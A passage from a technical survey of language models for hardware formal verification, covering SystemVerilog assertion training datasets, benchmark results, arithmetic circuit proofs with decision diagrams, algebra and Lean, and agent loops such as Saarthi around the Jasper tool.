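Companies rarely publish their assertions, and public assertions seldom come with a description of what they check. Wu and colleagues could extract only 5,638 assertions from more than 4,000 open-source repositories, while public collections of RTL contain on the order of 100,000 modules. Researchers have therefore generated most of their training data.

VERT, the dataset that STELLAR also used, consists of about 20,000 synthetic code snippets with matching assertions. According to Zheng and colleagues, the snippets are `if` and `case` constructs with variable names from open-source projects. A typical snippet and the assertion for its second branch look like this:

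```
if (a)      x = y;
else if (b) x = z;

(!a && b) |-> (x == z)
```

*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) explains that the antecedent needs `!a` because the second branch runs only if the first does not. Without `!a`, the assertion fails when `a` and `b` are both high and `y` differs from `z`. The exercise trains a model to restate code, so it includes no English requirement, and the code is always taken as correct.

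Hybrid-NL2SVA instead trains on 4,070 assertions, drawn largely from textbooks, each paired with a one-sentence description written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Zheng and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model improved substantially after training on these pairs, and improved again when it could look up related material. Wu and colleagues could not include the system in their comparison because the data are not public.

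For CodeV-SVA, Wu and colleagues produced a much larger set from RTL:

1. They took 165,000 modules from GitHub and kept the 42,000 that have a clock and a reset.
2. The general model DeepSeek-V3.1 listed 324,000 properties of these modules and wrote an assertion for each.
3. Jasper proved 159,000 of the assertions on their modules.
4. DeepSeek-V3.1 translated each proven assertion into a sentence and the sentence back into an assertion. Jasper found the new assertion equivalent to the original in 105,000 cases.
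5. DeepSeek-V3.1 removed pairs with typical errors, and the researchers dropped pairs that an untrained 8-billion model solved five times out of five. DeepSeek-R1 then solved the remaining tasks, and the researchers kept its reasoning where the answer was equivalent. This left 83,000 examples.

The round trip in step 4 catches mistakes that a proof cannot. One generated assertion was meant to require that `term` be the negative of `mux_out` when `ctrl_comp` is high, and equal to `mux_out` otherwise:

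```
ctrl_comp |-> (term == (~mux_out + 1))
and !ctrl_comp |-> (term == mux_out)
```

SVA applies `and` before the arrows, so the second antecedent includes `!ctrl_comp`. The tool checks that antecedent only when `ctrl_comp` is high, so the assertion can never fail. Jasper proved the assertion, and a language model acting as judge accepted it. The version translated back from English had the brackets in the right places, and Jasper found that it was not equivalent to the original.

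Experts who examined 50 pairs judged 68 percent correct before this selection and 96 percent after it. Like Aditi and Hsiao's comparison of sentences, the selection can still miss an error that the model makes in both directions.

Without the reasoning examples, an 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on NL2SVA-Human when trained on the 105,000 selected pairs (63.5 percent) than when trained on all 159,000 (51.2 percent). Adding DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and the other filters raised the score to 72 percent.

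Wu and colleagues also trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on VERT, using DeepSeek-V3.1 to write sentences to pair with its 20,000 assertions. The model's score on NL2SVA-Human fell from 32.3 percent before training to 1.9 percent after. Skill at restating code evidently does not carry over to translating sentences, though this does not show that VERT fails at its own task, since it was not designed for translation.

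### Learning from near misses

Ordinary training rewards a model for reproducing the reference text, so it treats an answer with `|->` in place of `|=>` as almost correct, although the two operators describe different behaviour. Zou and colleagues address this in two stages. The first is ordinary training that progresses from single-cycle assertions to delays and then liveness, and it counts errors in timing operators three times as much as other errors.

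In the second stage, the 7-billion-parameter student model writes eight assertions for each training sentence. A free checker built on SymbiYosys tests whether each assertion implies the reference assertion and whether the reference implies it, up to a limited number of cycles. An equivalent assertion gets a weight of 1, a weaker one 0.6 and a stronger one 0.4. The training step discards all others.

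The 14-billion CodeV-SVA model serves as the teacher and sees the reference. At each position in a retained assertion, training compares the teacher's probabilities for the next word fragment with the student's. If D(y) is the average difference for assertion y and w(y) its weight, the student's training minimises

```
Σ w(y)·D(y) / Σ w(y)
```

Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the size of the training step steady. However, if only one of the eight assertions survives, its weight cancels out, so an assertion weaker than the reference counts as much as one equivalent to it.

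Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which raised the score on NL2SVA-Human from 25.3 to 70.9 percent. Adding the teacher without checking raised it to 77.2 percent, and weighting by the checker's verdicts added another 1.6 points, little more than one task. Reinforcement learning on the verdicts alone, with no teacher, reached 74.7 percent. Because each method was trained only once, the evidence for learning from a teacher is much stronger than that for the weighting.

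In a comparison on 379 outputs, Jasper confirmed all 144 assertions that the free checker had marked as equivalent. But the free checker cannot handle liveness properties, and it rejected many outputs that Jasper accepted, so Zou and colleagues used Jasper for the final scores.

### Small trained models against large general ones

CodeV-SVA supports the claim that a small trained model can match a much larger general one, at least at translating given sentences into assertions. Training more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's score, and the 14-billion version finished four points ahead of GPT-5 on NL2SVA-Human. Its lead over DeepSeek-R1 was only 1.2 points, or about one task. Larger models also helped produce the training data. DeepSeek-V3.1 generated the training pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 supplied the reasoning.

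Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs*, report a wider gap. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, on assertions from a company's private repository. A parser extracted the signals and structure of each assertion, and GPT-5.2 wrote a description under those constraints. The comparison included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4, with the test assertions sorted by how deeply their operators are nested:

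| nesting depth | answers that compiled | equivalent, among those that compiled | lead over Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 96.9% | not stated |
| 2 | 98.5% | 89.2% | 24.5 points |
| 3 | 83.8% | 79.1% | 26.0 points |
| 4 | 74.2% | 62.1% | 17.5 points |

The equivalence rate excludes answers that failed to compile, and at depths 3 and 4 the general models' answers compiled more often than the trained model's. At depth 4, about 46 percent of all the trained model's answers were equivalent (0.742 × 0.621). Gemini's share was below 44.6 percent, the figure it would reach if all its answers compiled. The trained model's lead could therefore be as small as 1.5 points at depth 4, but it is at least 13 points at depth 3.

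The test also favored the trained model. Fu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and then set aside a tenth of the collection for testing, so the test assertions came from the same repository as the training data, with descriptions from the same process. The result suggests that a company can train a good model for its own style of assertion, but not that the model would keep its lead on assertions from other sources.

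*ChatSVA* takes on the larger task of starting from a specification. As Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChatSVA*, describe it, GPT-4o turns the document into a verification plan. Three separately trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B then list the features to verify, break each feature into individual checks and write the assertions. On 24 designs from FIXME, a public benchmark, the results were as follows:

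| system | correct, among assertions that compiled | bug-detection score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.1% | 4.2% |
| AssertLLM, rebuilt with GPT-4o | 62.8% | 7.5% |
| ChatSVA's steps, GPT-4o throughout | 72.9% | 20.8% |
| ChatSVA with the trained models | 96.1% | 82.5% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because both use the same steps. They show a large benefit from training, but the baseline is GPT-4o, a 2024 model. ChatSVA also wrote 139.5 assertions per design, more than 18 times as many as GPT-4o alone, and a larger set has more chances to catch a bug. Zheng and colleagues raise a related problem with AssertCraft, which Shahidzadeh, Ghavami and colleagues present in *Automated Verilog Assertion Generation Using Fine-Tuned LLMs with Subtask-Specific Iterative Prompting*. Because AssertCraft combines training with a repair loop, it is hard to tell how much the training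 contributed.

### Overlap between training and test code

A trained model may score well because its training data contained the test tasks or close copies of them. To guard against this, Wu and colleagues filtered their training data for sequences of 13 words or symbols that also appear in the benchmarks. Zou and colleagues searched the resulting 81,640 training examples for exact matches with FVEval and found no shared assertions, RTL modules, module names or descriptions.

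These checks make simple copying unlikely, but they could still miss a circuit that appears in the training data under different names, and queues and arbiters like those in NL2SVA-Human are common on GitHub. FVEval's tasks have been public since 2024, so they may also have entered the training data of general models.

Other studies offer less protection against overlap between training and test data. Fu and colleagues do not report checking for overlap between ChatSVA's training data and FIXME, a benchmark that three of them helped create. Pulavarthi and colleagues trained two models on 75 percent of AssertionBench and tested them on the rest. One, CodeLlama 2, produced considerably more provable assertions after training. But the mining tools GoldMine and HARM had generated the training assertions, so the model may have learned the tools' templates along with any general skill.

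### Translating a sentence and choosing what to check

In the NL2SVA tasks, a person or a program has already decided what the assertion should check. For the two-client arbiter, a model might be given the sentence "If both clients have stored requests, neither holds the grant and `robin` is 0, client 0 gets the grant next." A good translator turns this into a correct assertion, but an engineer with only the specification must first realise that this case deserves one. A model with a perfect NL2SVA score might never propose that assertion, and a benchmark that scores one sentence at a time would not detect the omission.

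Wu and colleagues also tested their 8-billion-parameter translator, CodeV-SVA, within a larger system. They used GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 with AssertionForge's method to choose what to check, then compared two ways of translating the resulting sentences into assertions. On the openMSP430 microcontroller, with GPT-4o choosing the properties, Jasper proved 196 of 1,013 assertions when GPT-4o also did the translation and 484 of 1,044 when CodeV-SVA did. Among the assertions that compiled, the proven share rose from 25 to 56 percent, so better syntax explains only part of the improvement.

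Better translation does not improve the choice of properties, though, and the number of proofs is an ambiguous measure of translation quality. If GPT-4o's sentence describes behaviour that the circuit does not have, a faithful translation should fail. CodeV-SVA was trained on assertions that Jasper had proved on the accompanying RTL, so it may sometimes translate a false sentence into an assertion that fits the code. Comparing the assertions with the sentences would show whether it does, but Wu and colleagues counted only proofs.

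ChatSVA is the exception among these systems, because two of its trained models learn to choose and divide up the checks. Experts reviewed the feature lists used to train the first. However, the experiment replaced GPT-4o in all three later steps at once, so it does not separate the effect of better choices from that of better translation. Testing the choice of properties requires scoring a whole set of assertions, which two 2026 benchmarks, HierSVA and AssertLLM2, try to do. Training can also target other kinds of assertion. For example, the model trained for AFRA writes helper assertions for proofs that a tool cannot finish alone.

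## 2024 to 2026: adders and multipliers

For most circuits, someone has to work out what to check before writing an assertion. For an adder or a multiplier, one line covers everything: the output must equal a + b, or a × b for the inputs from some cycles earlier. The hard part is the proof, which a formal tool may be unable to complete even when the circuit and the assertion are both correct.

### One line, and how it goes wrong

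Take an adder without registers that adds two 8-bit numbers, `a` and `b`, and an incoming carry, `cin`. It outputs an 8-bit `sum` and a carry, `cout`. With the clock set elsewhere, the whole specification is

```
add: assert property ({cout, sum} == a + b + cin);
```

The braces join the two outputs into a 9-bit number. SystemVerilog then calculates the right-hand side with 9 bits too, so for 200 + 100 both sides are 300. If a model writes `sum == a + b + cin` instead, the assertion is true but weaker, because both sides are 44 (300 − 256) and a broken carry output goes unnoticed.

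A three-stage pipelined multiplier accepts a new pair of numbers in every cycle and delivers each product three cycles later. If `valid` marks the cycles with real inputs and `$past(x, 3)` is the value of `x` three cycles earlier, the assertion is

```
mul: assert property (valid |-> ##3 (p == $past(a,3) * $past(b,3)));
```

Here is a correct run with 8-bit inputs and a 16-bit product:

| cycle | valid | a | b | p |
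|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 600 |

In cycle 3, the assertion compares 600 with 20 × 30. Small changes to the consequent make it compare 600 with something else:

| consequent | value in cycle 3 | mistake |
|---|---|---|
| `p == a * b` | 36 | uses the current inputs |
| `p == $past(a,2) * $past(b,2)` | 10 | latency one cycle short |
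| `p == $past(a * b, 3)` | 88 | product cut to 8 bits |

The last mistake is easy to miss. SystemVerilog evaluates the argument of `$past` separately from the rest of the expression, at the width of `a` and `b`, so it keeps only the low 8 bits of 600.

A formal tool refutes all three versions with a short counterexample. Adding an assumption that `a` and `b` never change would make the first two versions true, but the proof would then also succeed for a faulty pipeline that multiplies `a` from one cycle by `b` from the next.

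Müller, Liu and Drechsler (2026), in *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs*, print an assertion that uses the wrong cycle's inputs. In their system, one agent rewrites the requirements as structured "Given, When, Then" scenarios, and two others write RTL and assertions from them. Their running example is a 16-bit arithmetic unit that stores `a + b` in the register `result` at the clock tick. The main part of the assertion for addition is

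```
(opcode == 4'b0000) |-> ##1 (result == (a + b))
```

Suppose the inputs are 3 and 4 in one cycle and 10 and 1 in the next. The register then holds 7, but the assertion requires 11. As Müller and colleagues explain, the assertion follows the structure of the scenario. The scenario puts the operands before the clock edge and the result after it, but a literal translation omits that the operands belong to the earlier cycle. The correct consequent is `result == $past(a) + $past(b)`.

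### Why adders are easy and multipliers are not

Two 8-bit operands give 65,536 input pairs, which a computer can try in well under a second. Two 64-bit operands give 2¹²⁸ pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which would take around 10²² years to try at a billion pairs per second. For a circuit without registers, checking a single cycle is a complete proof, so the only difficulty is solving one formula to determine whether any input makes the output differ from the specification.

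Binary decision diagrams were an early way to answer such questions. A diagram represents one output bit as a graph in which each node tests an input bit and has one branch for 0 and one for 1. The graph merges nodes that lead to the same results. If the order of the tests is fixed, two circuits compute the same function exactly when their diagrams are identical, so a tool can build both diagrams and compare them.

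For an adder, a good order is a₀, b₀, a₁, b₁ and so on. After each pair, only the carry affects the higher bits. The diagram therefore needs two nodes to test the next bit of `a`, one for each value of the carry. It needs only one node for the next bit of `b`, because if the bit of `a` equals the incoming carry, the outgoing carry is already settled. That makes three nodes per pair, however many bits came before. *PolyAdd* (Drechsler, 2020) gives an upper bound of 3i + 7 nodes for sum bit i, or 196 for the top bit of a 64-bit adder. If all of `a` came before all of `b`, the number of cases needing separate nodes would double with every extra bit.

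A proof can be hard even when the final diagram is small, because the tool also builds diagrams for the signals inside the circuit. Drechsler showed that these internal diagrams stay small in three designs: the ripple-carry adder, which passes the carry from bit to bit; the conditional-sum adder, which computes the upper half for both possible carries and then selects one; and the carry-lookahead adder, which calculates the carries in parallel.

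In a multiplier, every bit of `a` is multiplied by every bit of `b`, so no single carry can summarise the bits already tested. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that binary decision diagrams for the middle bits of the product grow exponentially with the operand width, whatever the variable order. Li, Li and Xu (2026) note in *Arisca* that SAT solvers also often need exponential time on heavily optimised arithmetic circuits.

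### Treating the circuit as algebra

Algebraic methods treat bits as the numbers 0 and 1. A half adder, which adds two bits x and y, satisfies s + 2c = x + y, where s is the sum bit and c is the carry bit. A full adder adds a third bit z and satisfies s + 2c = x + y + z.

A 2-bit multiplier needs four AND gates, which form the products of single bits, and two half adders. One half adder adds a₁b₀ and a₀b₁ and produces the output p₁ and a carry k. The other adds a₁b₁ and k and produces p₂ and p₃. To verify the circuit, a tool subtracts the desired product from the output and replaces each signal by what produces it, working back towards the inputs:

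```
  8p₃ + 4p₂ + 2p₁ + p₀ − (2a₁ + a₀)(2b₁ + b₀)
= 4(a₁b₁ + k) + 2p₁ + p₀ − (2a₁ + a₀)(2b₁ + b₀)
= 4a₁b₁ + 2(a₁b₀ + a₀b₁) + a₀b₀ − (2a₁ + a₀)(2b₁ + b₀)
= 0
```

If the result is zero, the circuit is correct for all inputs, and no one has had to go through the cases.

Real circuits are described as individual gates, which makes the simple equations for adders hard to identify. Kaufmann and Berthomieu (2024) show in *Extracting Linear Relations from Gröbner Bases for Formal Verification of And-Inverter Graphs* that the expression for a 2-bit multiplier made of AND gates and inverters grows from 8 terms to 13 after four substitutions. For 16-bit multipliers, it can exceed a million terms. Tools therefore try to find the half and full adders first.

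The last stage of a multiplier, which adds two long numbers, is particularly hard to verify if the designer chose a fast adder such as carry-lookahead. One tool, AMulet2, replaces that adder with a ripple-carry adder, uses a SAT solver to prove the two equivalent, and verifies the rest of the multiplier by algebra. Kaufmann and Saccomani (2026), in *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification*, combined the two proofs into one theorem in Lean 4, a proof assistant whose small core checks formal proofs. Lean reads the circuit file itself, so a translation error in AMulet2 cannot make the theorem describe the wrong circuit. They certified all 192 multipliers in a benchmark with 64-bit operands, and Lean checked each theorem in less than seven minutes.

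Arisca, a tool built by Li and colleagues, runs several algebraic strategies in parallel. It solved a 256-bit adder in 15 milliseconds and all 310 of their 64-bit multipliers. Optimising the gates made the multipliers harder to solve, because it mixes logic from neighbouring adders. Arisca solved 277 after one standard program had optimised them and 222 after another had.

Theorem proving at the chip designer Arm applies the same full-adder equation to whole words. *On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL Books* (Manjrekar, 2025) describes a procedure that automatically applies the equation throughout the network that sums the partial products. This takes less than a second for 64-bit operands. Engineers still have to model the RTL in restricted C++ and separately prove that the partial products are correct.

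None of these tools uses a language model. For integer multipliers of a fixed width, they would be hard to improve on. A language model might still help with designs that the tools' strategies do not fit, or with proofs that cover every width at once.

### Module by module with Z3

At the Design Automation Conference in 2024, Qayyum, Hassan and colleagues, in *Late Breaking Results*, proposed building a proof upwards from the smallest part of a circuit. They used GPT-4 and Z3, a solver that handles numbers as well as Boolean logic:

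1. GPT-4 splits the Verilog code into modules and picks the simplest functional one, such as a full adder.
2. It writes a model of that module in Python for Z3, lists properties in English and translates them into the same form.
3. Z3 checks whether the properties can be satisfied together with the model.
4. A parser finds out which modules connect to this one, and GPT-4 writes properties about the connections.
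5. The process repeats until it reaches the top of the design. If Z3 finds a counterexample, GPT-4 turns it into a simulation test.

The two case studies were a 4-bit ripple-carry adder and a 4-bit Dadda tree multiplier, which sums its partial products in a tree of small adders. One property of the full adder was `And(A, B, Cin, Sum, Cout)`, which requires all five signals to be 1. The property fixes all three inputs, and these determine the outputs, so a solution confirms one row of the truth table. Eight such properties, one for each row, would fully verify the full adder.

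The properties about connections are weaker. One correctly requires that if the first full adder produces no carry, the second receives none. Another should express that the first adder's sum does not depend on the second adder's inputs:

```
Not(Exists([A2, B2, Cin2], Sum1 == Xor(A2, B2, Cin2)))
```

Under this property, no values of the three inputs can have an XOR equal to `Sum1`. Such values always exist (for example, `A2` equal to `Sum1` and the other two inputs equal to 0), so the property can never hold. For the multiplier, a property of an AND gate requires both inputs to be 1 and does not mention the output.

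Qayyum and colleagues give no success rates or running times, and their paper includes no property stating that the whole adder computes a + b. The study shows that GPT-4 could produce plausible parts for a proof, but it doesn't show that those parts together formed a complete proof.

### From one bit to every width

What is missing is a statement that connects the modules to the numbers they represent. For the ripple-carry adder, induction over bit positions supplies it. The induction described earlier for assertions moved from one clock tick to the next, whereas this one moves from one bit to the next. At each bit i, the full adder satisfies

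```
2c(i+1) + s(i) = a(i) + b(i) + c(i)
```

Let A(i), B(i) and S(i) be the numbers formed by the low i bits of the two inputs and the sum. The claim is

```
S(i) + 2^i·c(i) = A(i) + B(i) + c(0)
```

For i = 0, no bits have been added yet, and both sides are c(0). Now suppose the claim holds for some i. The next bit adds 2^i·s(i) to the sum, and the new carry is worth 2^(i+1):

```
S(i+1) + 2^(i+1)·c(i+1)
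  = S(i) + 2^i·( s(i) + 2c(i+1) )
  = S(i) + 2^i·( a(i) + b(i) + c(i) )
  = A(i) + B(i) + c(0) + 2^i·a(i) + 2^i·b(i)
  = A(i+1) + B(i+1) + c(0)
```

The third line uses the full-adder equation, and the fourth uses the claim for i. The claim therefore holds at every position. For an n-bit adder, setting i = n gives the specification that the sum bits plus the final carry, weighted by 2ⁿ, equal the inputs plus the incoming carry.

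For 11 + 6 with four bits, the inputs are 1011 and 0110, and c(0) is 0:

| i | S(i) | c(i) | S(i) + 2^i·c(i) | A(i) + B(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 11 + 6 = 17 |

The output is 0001 with a carry of 1, which represents 1 + 16 = 17. The proof doesn't depend on the adder's width, so it holds for a 4,000-bit adder as well as a 4-bit one.

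### How consistent are the models?

A property that depends only on what a circuit computes should not change when a designer rewrites the circuit in another language. Qayyum, Ahmadi-Pour and colleagues tested this in *LLMs for Hardware Verification*, a 2024 Asian Test Symposium paper. ChatGPT-4 wrote properties in English for five arithmetic modules, each coded in the hardware languages SystemVerilog, Verilog and VHDL. A separate model converted the properties into vectors, and the researchers measured how closely the vectors for different languages pointed in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match.

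The average similarity scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.86, depending on the module and the pair of languages. ChatGPT-4 evidently did not produce the same list of properties each time. The scores are a poor measure of correctness because similar sentences can have opposite meanings, such as "the carry is 1" and "the carry is 0". No solver checked any of the properties.

At the 2026 VLSI Test Symposium, Müller, Qayyum and colleagues presented *Automation of Polynomial Formal Verification using Large Language Models*, in which five models wrote executable proofs, as Python scripts for Z3, instead of sentences. The scripts prove that the computation needed to verify an adder with decision diagrams grows no faster than a given polynomial, not that the adder adds correctly. Such proofs were tedious to write by hand.

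The system builds diagrams for an adder at several widths, such as 8, 16 and 32 bits, and counts the basic operations. It then fits a polynomial to the counts, and the model's script has to prove that the polynomial is a bound. Because the polynomial comes from measurements at particular widths, the result is weaker than Drechsler's bounds, which follow from the structure of the adder.

Each model wrote ten scripts, which ran on the three types of adder from *PolyAdd*. The table gives the number of successful proofs and how similar a model's scripts were to one another, in the structure of the code, in the functions of Z3 they called, and in the solver's internal states during the run:

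| model | ripple-carry | conditional-sum | carry-lookahead | code structure | Z3 calls | solver states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 16.7% | 29.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 12.5% | 35.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-coder | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22.8% | 22.2% | 0.0% |

The fifth model, Gemma 3, produced no usable code. GPT-5 wrote the most varied scripts and was also the most reliable, while Qwen3-coder's scripts were the most alike and almost all failed. Similarity among a model's scripts is therefore a poor sign that its proofs are good. With only ten scripts per model, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 could easily be due to chance.

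### Proofs for all widths in Lean

*CircuitProver* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to automating the induction. It starts from designs in Chisel, a language in which one piece of code describes a circuit for any width. A conventional program translates the design into Lean 4. An agent then turns the English specification into a theorem with the width as a variable, plans and writes the proof, and repairs it until Lean accepts it. After each success, the system stores general lemmas and notes on strategy for later proofs.

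One example is a carry-skip adder, which divides its inputs into blocks of b bits. If a block's two inputs are A and B and its incoming carry is C, its sum must be the remainder when A + B + C is divided by 2^b, and its outgoing carry must be the quotient. To save time, the circuit passes the incoming carry straight on if the two inputs differ in every bit.

The agent had to prove that this shortcut is safe. If the inputs differ in every bit, they add up to D − 1. With 4-bit blocks, for example, 1010 and 0101 give 10 + 5 = 15. The block then produces a carry only if an incoming carry raises the total to 16, so the outgoing carry equals the incoming one. The rest of the proof is the induction above with D in place of 2, and the system saved that step as a lemma for other adders built from blocks.

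With Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, CircuitProver proved all 63 tasks in the researchers' benchmark, 34 of them arithmetic. It also proved the multipliers and dividers of two open-source processors, XiangShan and Rocket. Without the stored lemmas and guidance, the same model proved 58 tasks and needed an average of 9.2 attempts instead of 4.6. With them, Rocket's divider took 95 attempts instead of 223, but XiangShan's multiplier took 13 instead of 9.

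The choice of model mattered more. With the full system, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved 31 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 proved 47 and Sonnet 5 proved 60. Opus without help did almost as well as Sonnet 5 with the full system.

Lean checks that a proof establishes its theorem, but not that the theorem describes the circuit correctly. Yang and colleagues tested the translated designs and the specifications by simulating every input at small widths, which could miss errors that appear only at larger widths. Their theorems also describe the Chisel design, whereas Kaufmann and Saccomani certify the gate-level circuit.

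### Floating-point numbers

The one-line property works only if SystemVerilog has an operator for the operation. Its `+` treats bit vectors as integers, so it cannot add floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa that holds the digits. To add two of them, a circuit shifts one mantissa until the exponents match, adds the mantissas, and rounds the result.

In *Formal that "Floats" High*, Mohanty, Viswambharan and Gadde (2025), three engineers at the chipmaker Infineon, verified a single-precision (32-bit) adder against a reference model, both written in SystemVerilog. Two handwritten assertions, one for the shift and one for the addition and rounding, reached 98.42 percent formal coverage, and Jasper proved them in 0.073 seconds. The two designs work through the same steps, which partly explains the speed but also means that a mistake common to both would go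 unnoticed.

With the reference model, GPT-5 needed three assertions to match that coverage after engineers helped correct its output. Without the reference model, the assertions had to describe the details of rounding. GPT-5 then needed 21 assertions to reach 92.3 percent coverage, again with help, and three other models reached only 67 to 79 percent. Before the engineers helped, Jasper had proved 12 of GPT-5's 18 assertions and 3 of GPT-4o's 12.

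### Time and bit width

Few of these experiments test whether a model can write assertions about time:

| circuit | source | what the model writes | temporal assertions | bit width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arithmetic unit | Müller and colleagues | SVA | yes, with a one-cycle delay | 16 |
| floating-point adder | Mohanty and colleagues | SVA | no, same cycle only | 32 |
| adder and Dadda multiplier | Qayyum and colleagues | properties for Z3 | no | 4 |
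| five arithmetic modules | Qayyum and colleagues | English sentences | no | not stated, nothing proved |
| three types of adder | Müller and colleagues | Z3 scripts about cost | no | widths such as 8, 16 and 32 |
| 63 Chisel designs | Yang and colleagues | Lean theorems | no, but theorems about state changes | any the design allows |

Only one assertion in the table has a delay, and it reads its operands a cycle too late. None of these studies measures how often a model gets the latency of a pipelined multiplier right. The strongest proofs are written in Lean and don't use SVA.

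## 2025 and 2026: agents that run the formal tool and repair their assertions

Most of the systems described so far write their assertions and stop, which leaves an engineer to deal with everything the formal tool rejects. That can be most of the output, as it was with Spec2Assertion. An agent takes over some of this work. It is a language model that runs tools in a loop, reads their output and decides what to do next. In formal verification, the full loop has six steps:

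1. Read the specification and write a plan, which lists in English what to check.
2. Turn each entry into an assertion.
3. Compile the assertions and correct the ones that the tool cannot read.
4. Run the proofs.
5. Read the counterexample for each refuted assertion, and change the assertion, the assumptions or the RTL.
6. Look for parts of the design that the proofs leave uncovered, add entries to the plan and start again.

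Few systems cover all six, and step 5 has proved the hardest.

### Feedback from a simulator

An early version of the loop used a simulator instead of a formal tool. In *ChIRAAG*, Mali, Maddala and colleagues (2024) sorted each specification by hand into a fixed format with labelled fields, such as functions and timing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote assertions from the formatted specification, a simulator ran them on test cases, and a script passed the error messages back to the model. On six modules from OpenTitan, 27 percent of the initial assertions contained errors. For a timer, seven of the ten initial assertions were correct, and repairing the other three took twelve rounds, seven for syntax and five for errors such as wrong timing.

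If a test fails because the circuit's output is wrong, ChIRAAG stops and asks a person to inspect the design. Mali and colleagues demonstrated this on a 4-bit adder in which an OR replaced an XOR. The assertion about the sum bits failed on the faulty adder and passed after the repair. But it checks much less than it seems to. Cut down to two bits, it reads:

```
@(posedge C0) S[0] |-> (A[0] ^ B[0] ^ C0) && S[1] |-> (A[1] ^ B[1] ^ C1)
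```

SVA applies `&&` before the arrows, so this assertion tests only the upper bit, and only when both sum bits are 1 and the lower one is correct. It also uses the incoming carry `C0` as its clock, so the check runs only when the carry rises. An adder whose sum was always 0 would pass. Since the assertion holds on the correct adder, the simulator sends no error message that would prompt the model to improve it.

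### Saarthi's team of agents

*Saarthi* (Kumar, Gadde and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole verification loop around Jasper. Its developers, at Infineon, call it the first AI formal verification engineer. One agent, the "formal verification lead", writes the verification plan. Others write an assertion for each entry, and critic agents review the results. If the agents have not settled on an assertion after five rounds, Saarthi asks a human, who can supply the answer, let the agents continue or end the conversation. Jasper then runs the proofs, and agents analyse the counterexamples and fix the assertions. A final agent checks the coverage and reports gaps to the lead.

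In a trial on a queue, Jasper proved 43 percent of the assertions from a single prompt and all of them after iterative refinement. The main test, on 15 designs at three levels of difficulty, went less smoothly. Each model had three runs per design. These are some of the results with GPT-4o:

| level | design | assertions proven, runs 1 to 3 | coverage, runs 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic | 4-state machine | 100%, 100%, 100% | 82%, 53%, 75% |
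| basic | 8-bit arithmetic unit | 20%, 8%, 38% | 93%, 96%, 93% |
| intermediate | queue | 55%, 59%, 50% | 92%, 92%, 50% |
| advanced | Booth multiplier | 30%, 25%, 33% | 43%, 73%, 65% |
| advanced | round-robin arbiter | 50%, 42%, 22% | 87%, 73%, 86% |
| advanced | RISC-V processor core | 50%, 55%, 70% | 80%, 82%, 82% |

Difficulty level did not reliably predict the share of assertions proved, which was higher for the processor core than for the arithmetic unit. In one run on the arithmetic unit, Jasper proved only one of 13 assertions but coverage still reached 96 percent, so coverage can be high even when most of the plan has failed.

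In the version for DVCon, an industry conference on verification, Kumar, Gadde and colleagues also chart success rates, which they define as the share of runs that complete verification from end to end:

| model | basic | intermediate | advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.2% | 43.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.8% | 59.5% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 17.8% | 25.9% | 4.3% |

The Saarthi paper reports an overall efficacy of around 40 percent, close to the average for the two OpenAI models. It names GPT-4o as the best model, although GPT-4 Turbo leads at every level in this version. GPT-4o produced no assertions here for three of the five advanced designs, including the Booth multiplier and the arbiter, whereas the other version gives results for all five. Neither version reports how often a human had to step in, so it is hard to tell how much of the success was automatic.

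### A rulebook, retrieval and coverage holes

Kumar, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Saarthi for AGI*, added three things to the system in March 2026. The first is a rulebook, which makes the agents reduce each requirement to keywords (the signals, the type of property and the condition) and keeps a record of past mistakes. One requirement is that `o_done` must be 0 one cycle after any cycle with `i_start` at 1 and `enc_done` at 0. The agents' final versions were, in essence:

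```
without rulebook:  ($stable(i_start) && i_start && !enc_done) |=> !o_done
with rulebook:     disable iff (!rst_async_n)
                   (i_start && !enc_done) |=> !o_done
```

Without the rulebook, an agent tried to improve the assertion by adding `$stable(i_start)`. The assertion then skips the cycle where `i_start` rises and an operation begins. With the rulebook, the agents added a reset clause instead.

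The new version also retrieves background knowledge from a graph. For example, if a question is about AXI bursts, it can connect `WLAST`, which marks the last item of a burst, with the rule that a burst has `AWLEN` + 1 items. Finally, agents look for holes in the coverage and write assertions to fill them.

The paper's abstract announces a 70 percent improvement in accuracy and 50 percent fewer iterations to reach full coverage, but none of its tables compares the new Saarthi with the old one. They do show what happened when GPT-5 tried to fill coverage holes for up to five rounds by itself, and what a human engineer's guidance achieved in a separate experiment. The first three designs come from the CVDP benchmark:

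| design | assertions, first to last round | coverage, first to last round | coverage with human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| memory scheduler | 35 to 37 | 55.6% to 55.2% | 62.0% |
| AXI4-Lite interface | 104 to 232 | 45.4% to 48.9% | 67.1% |
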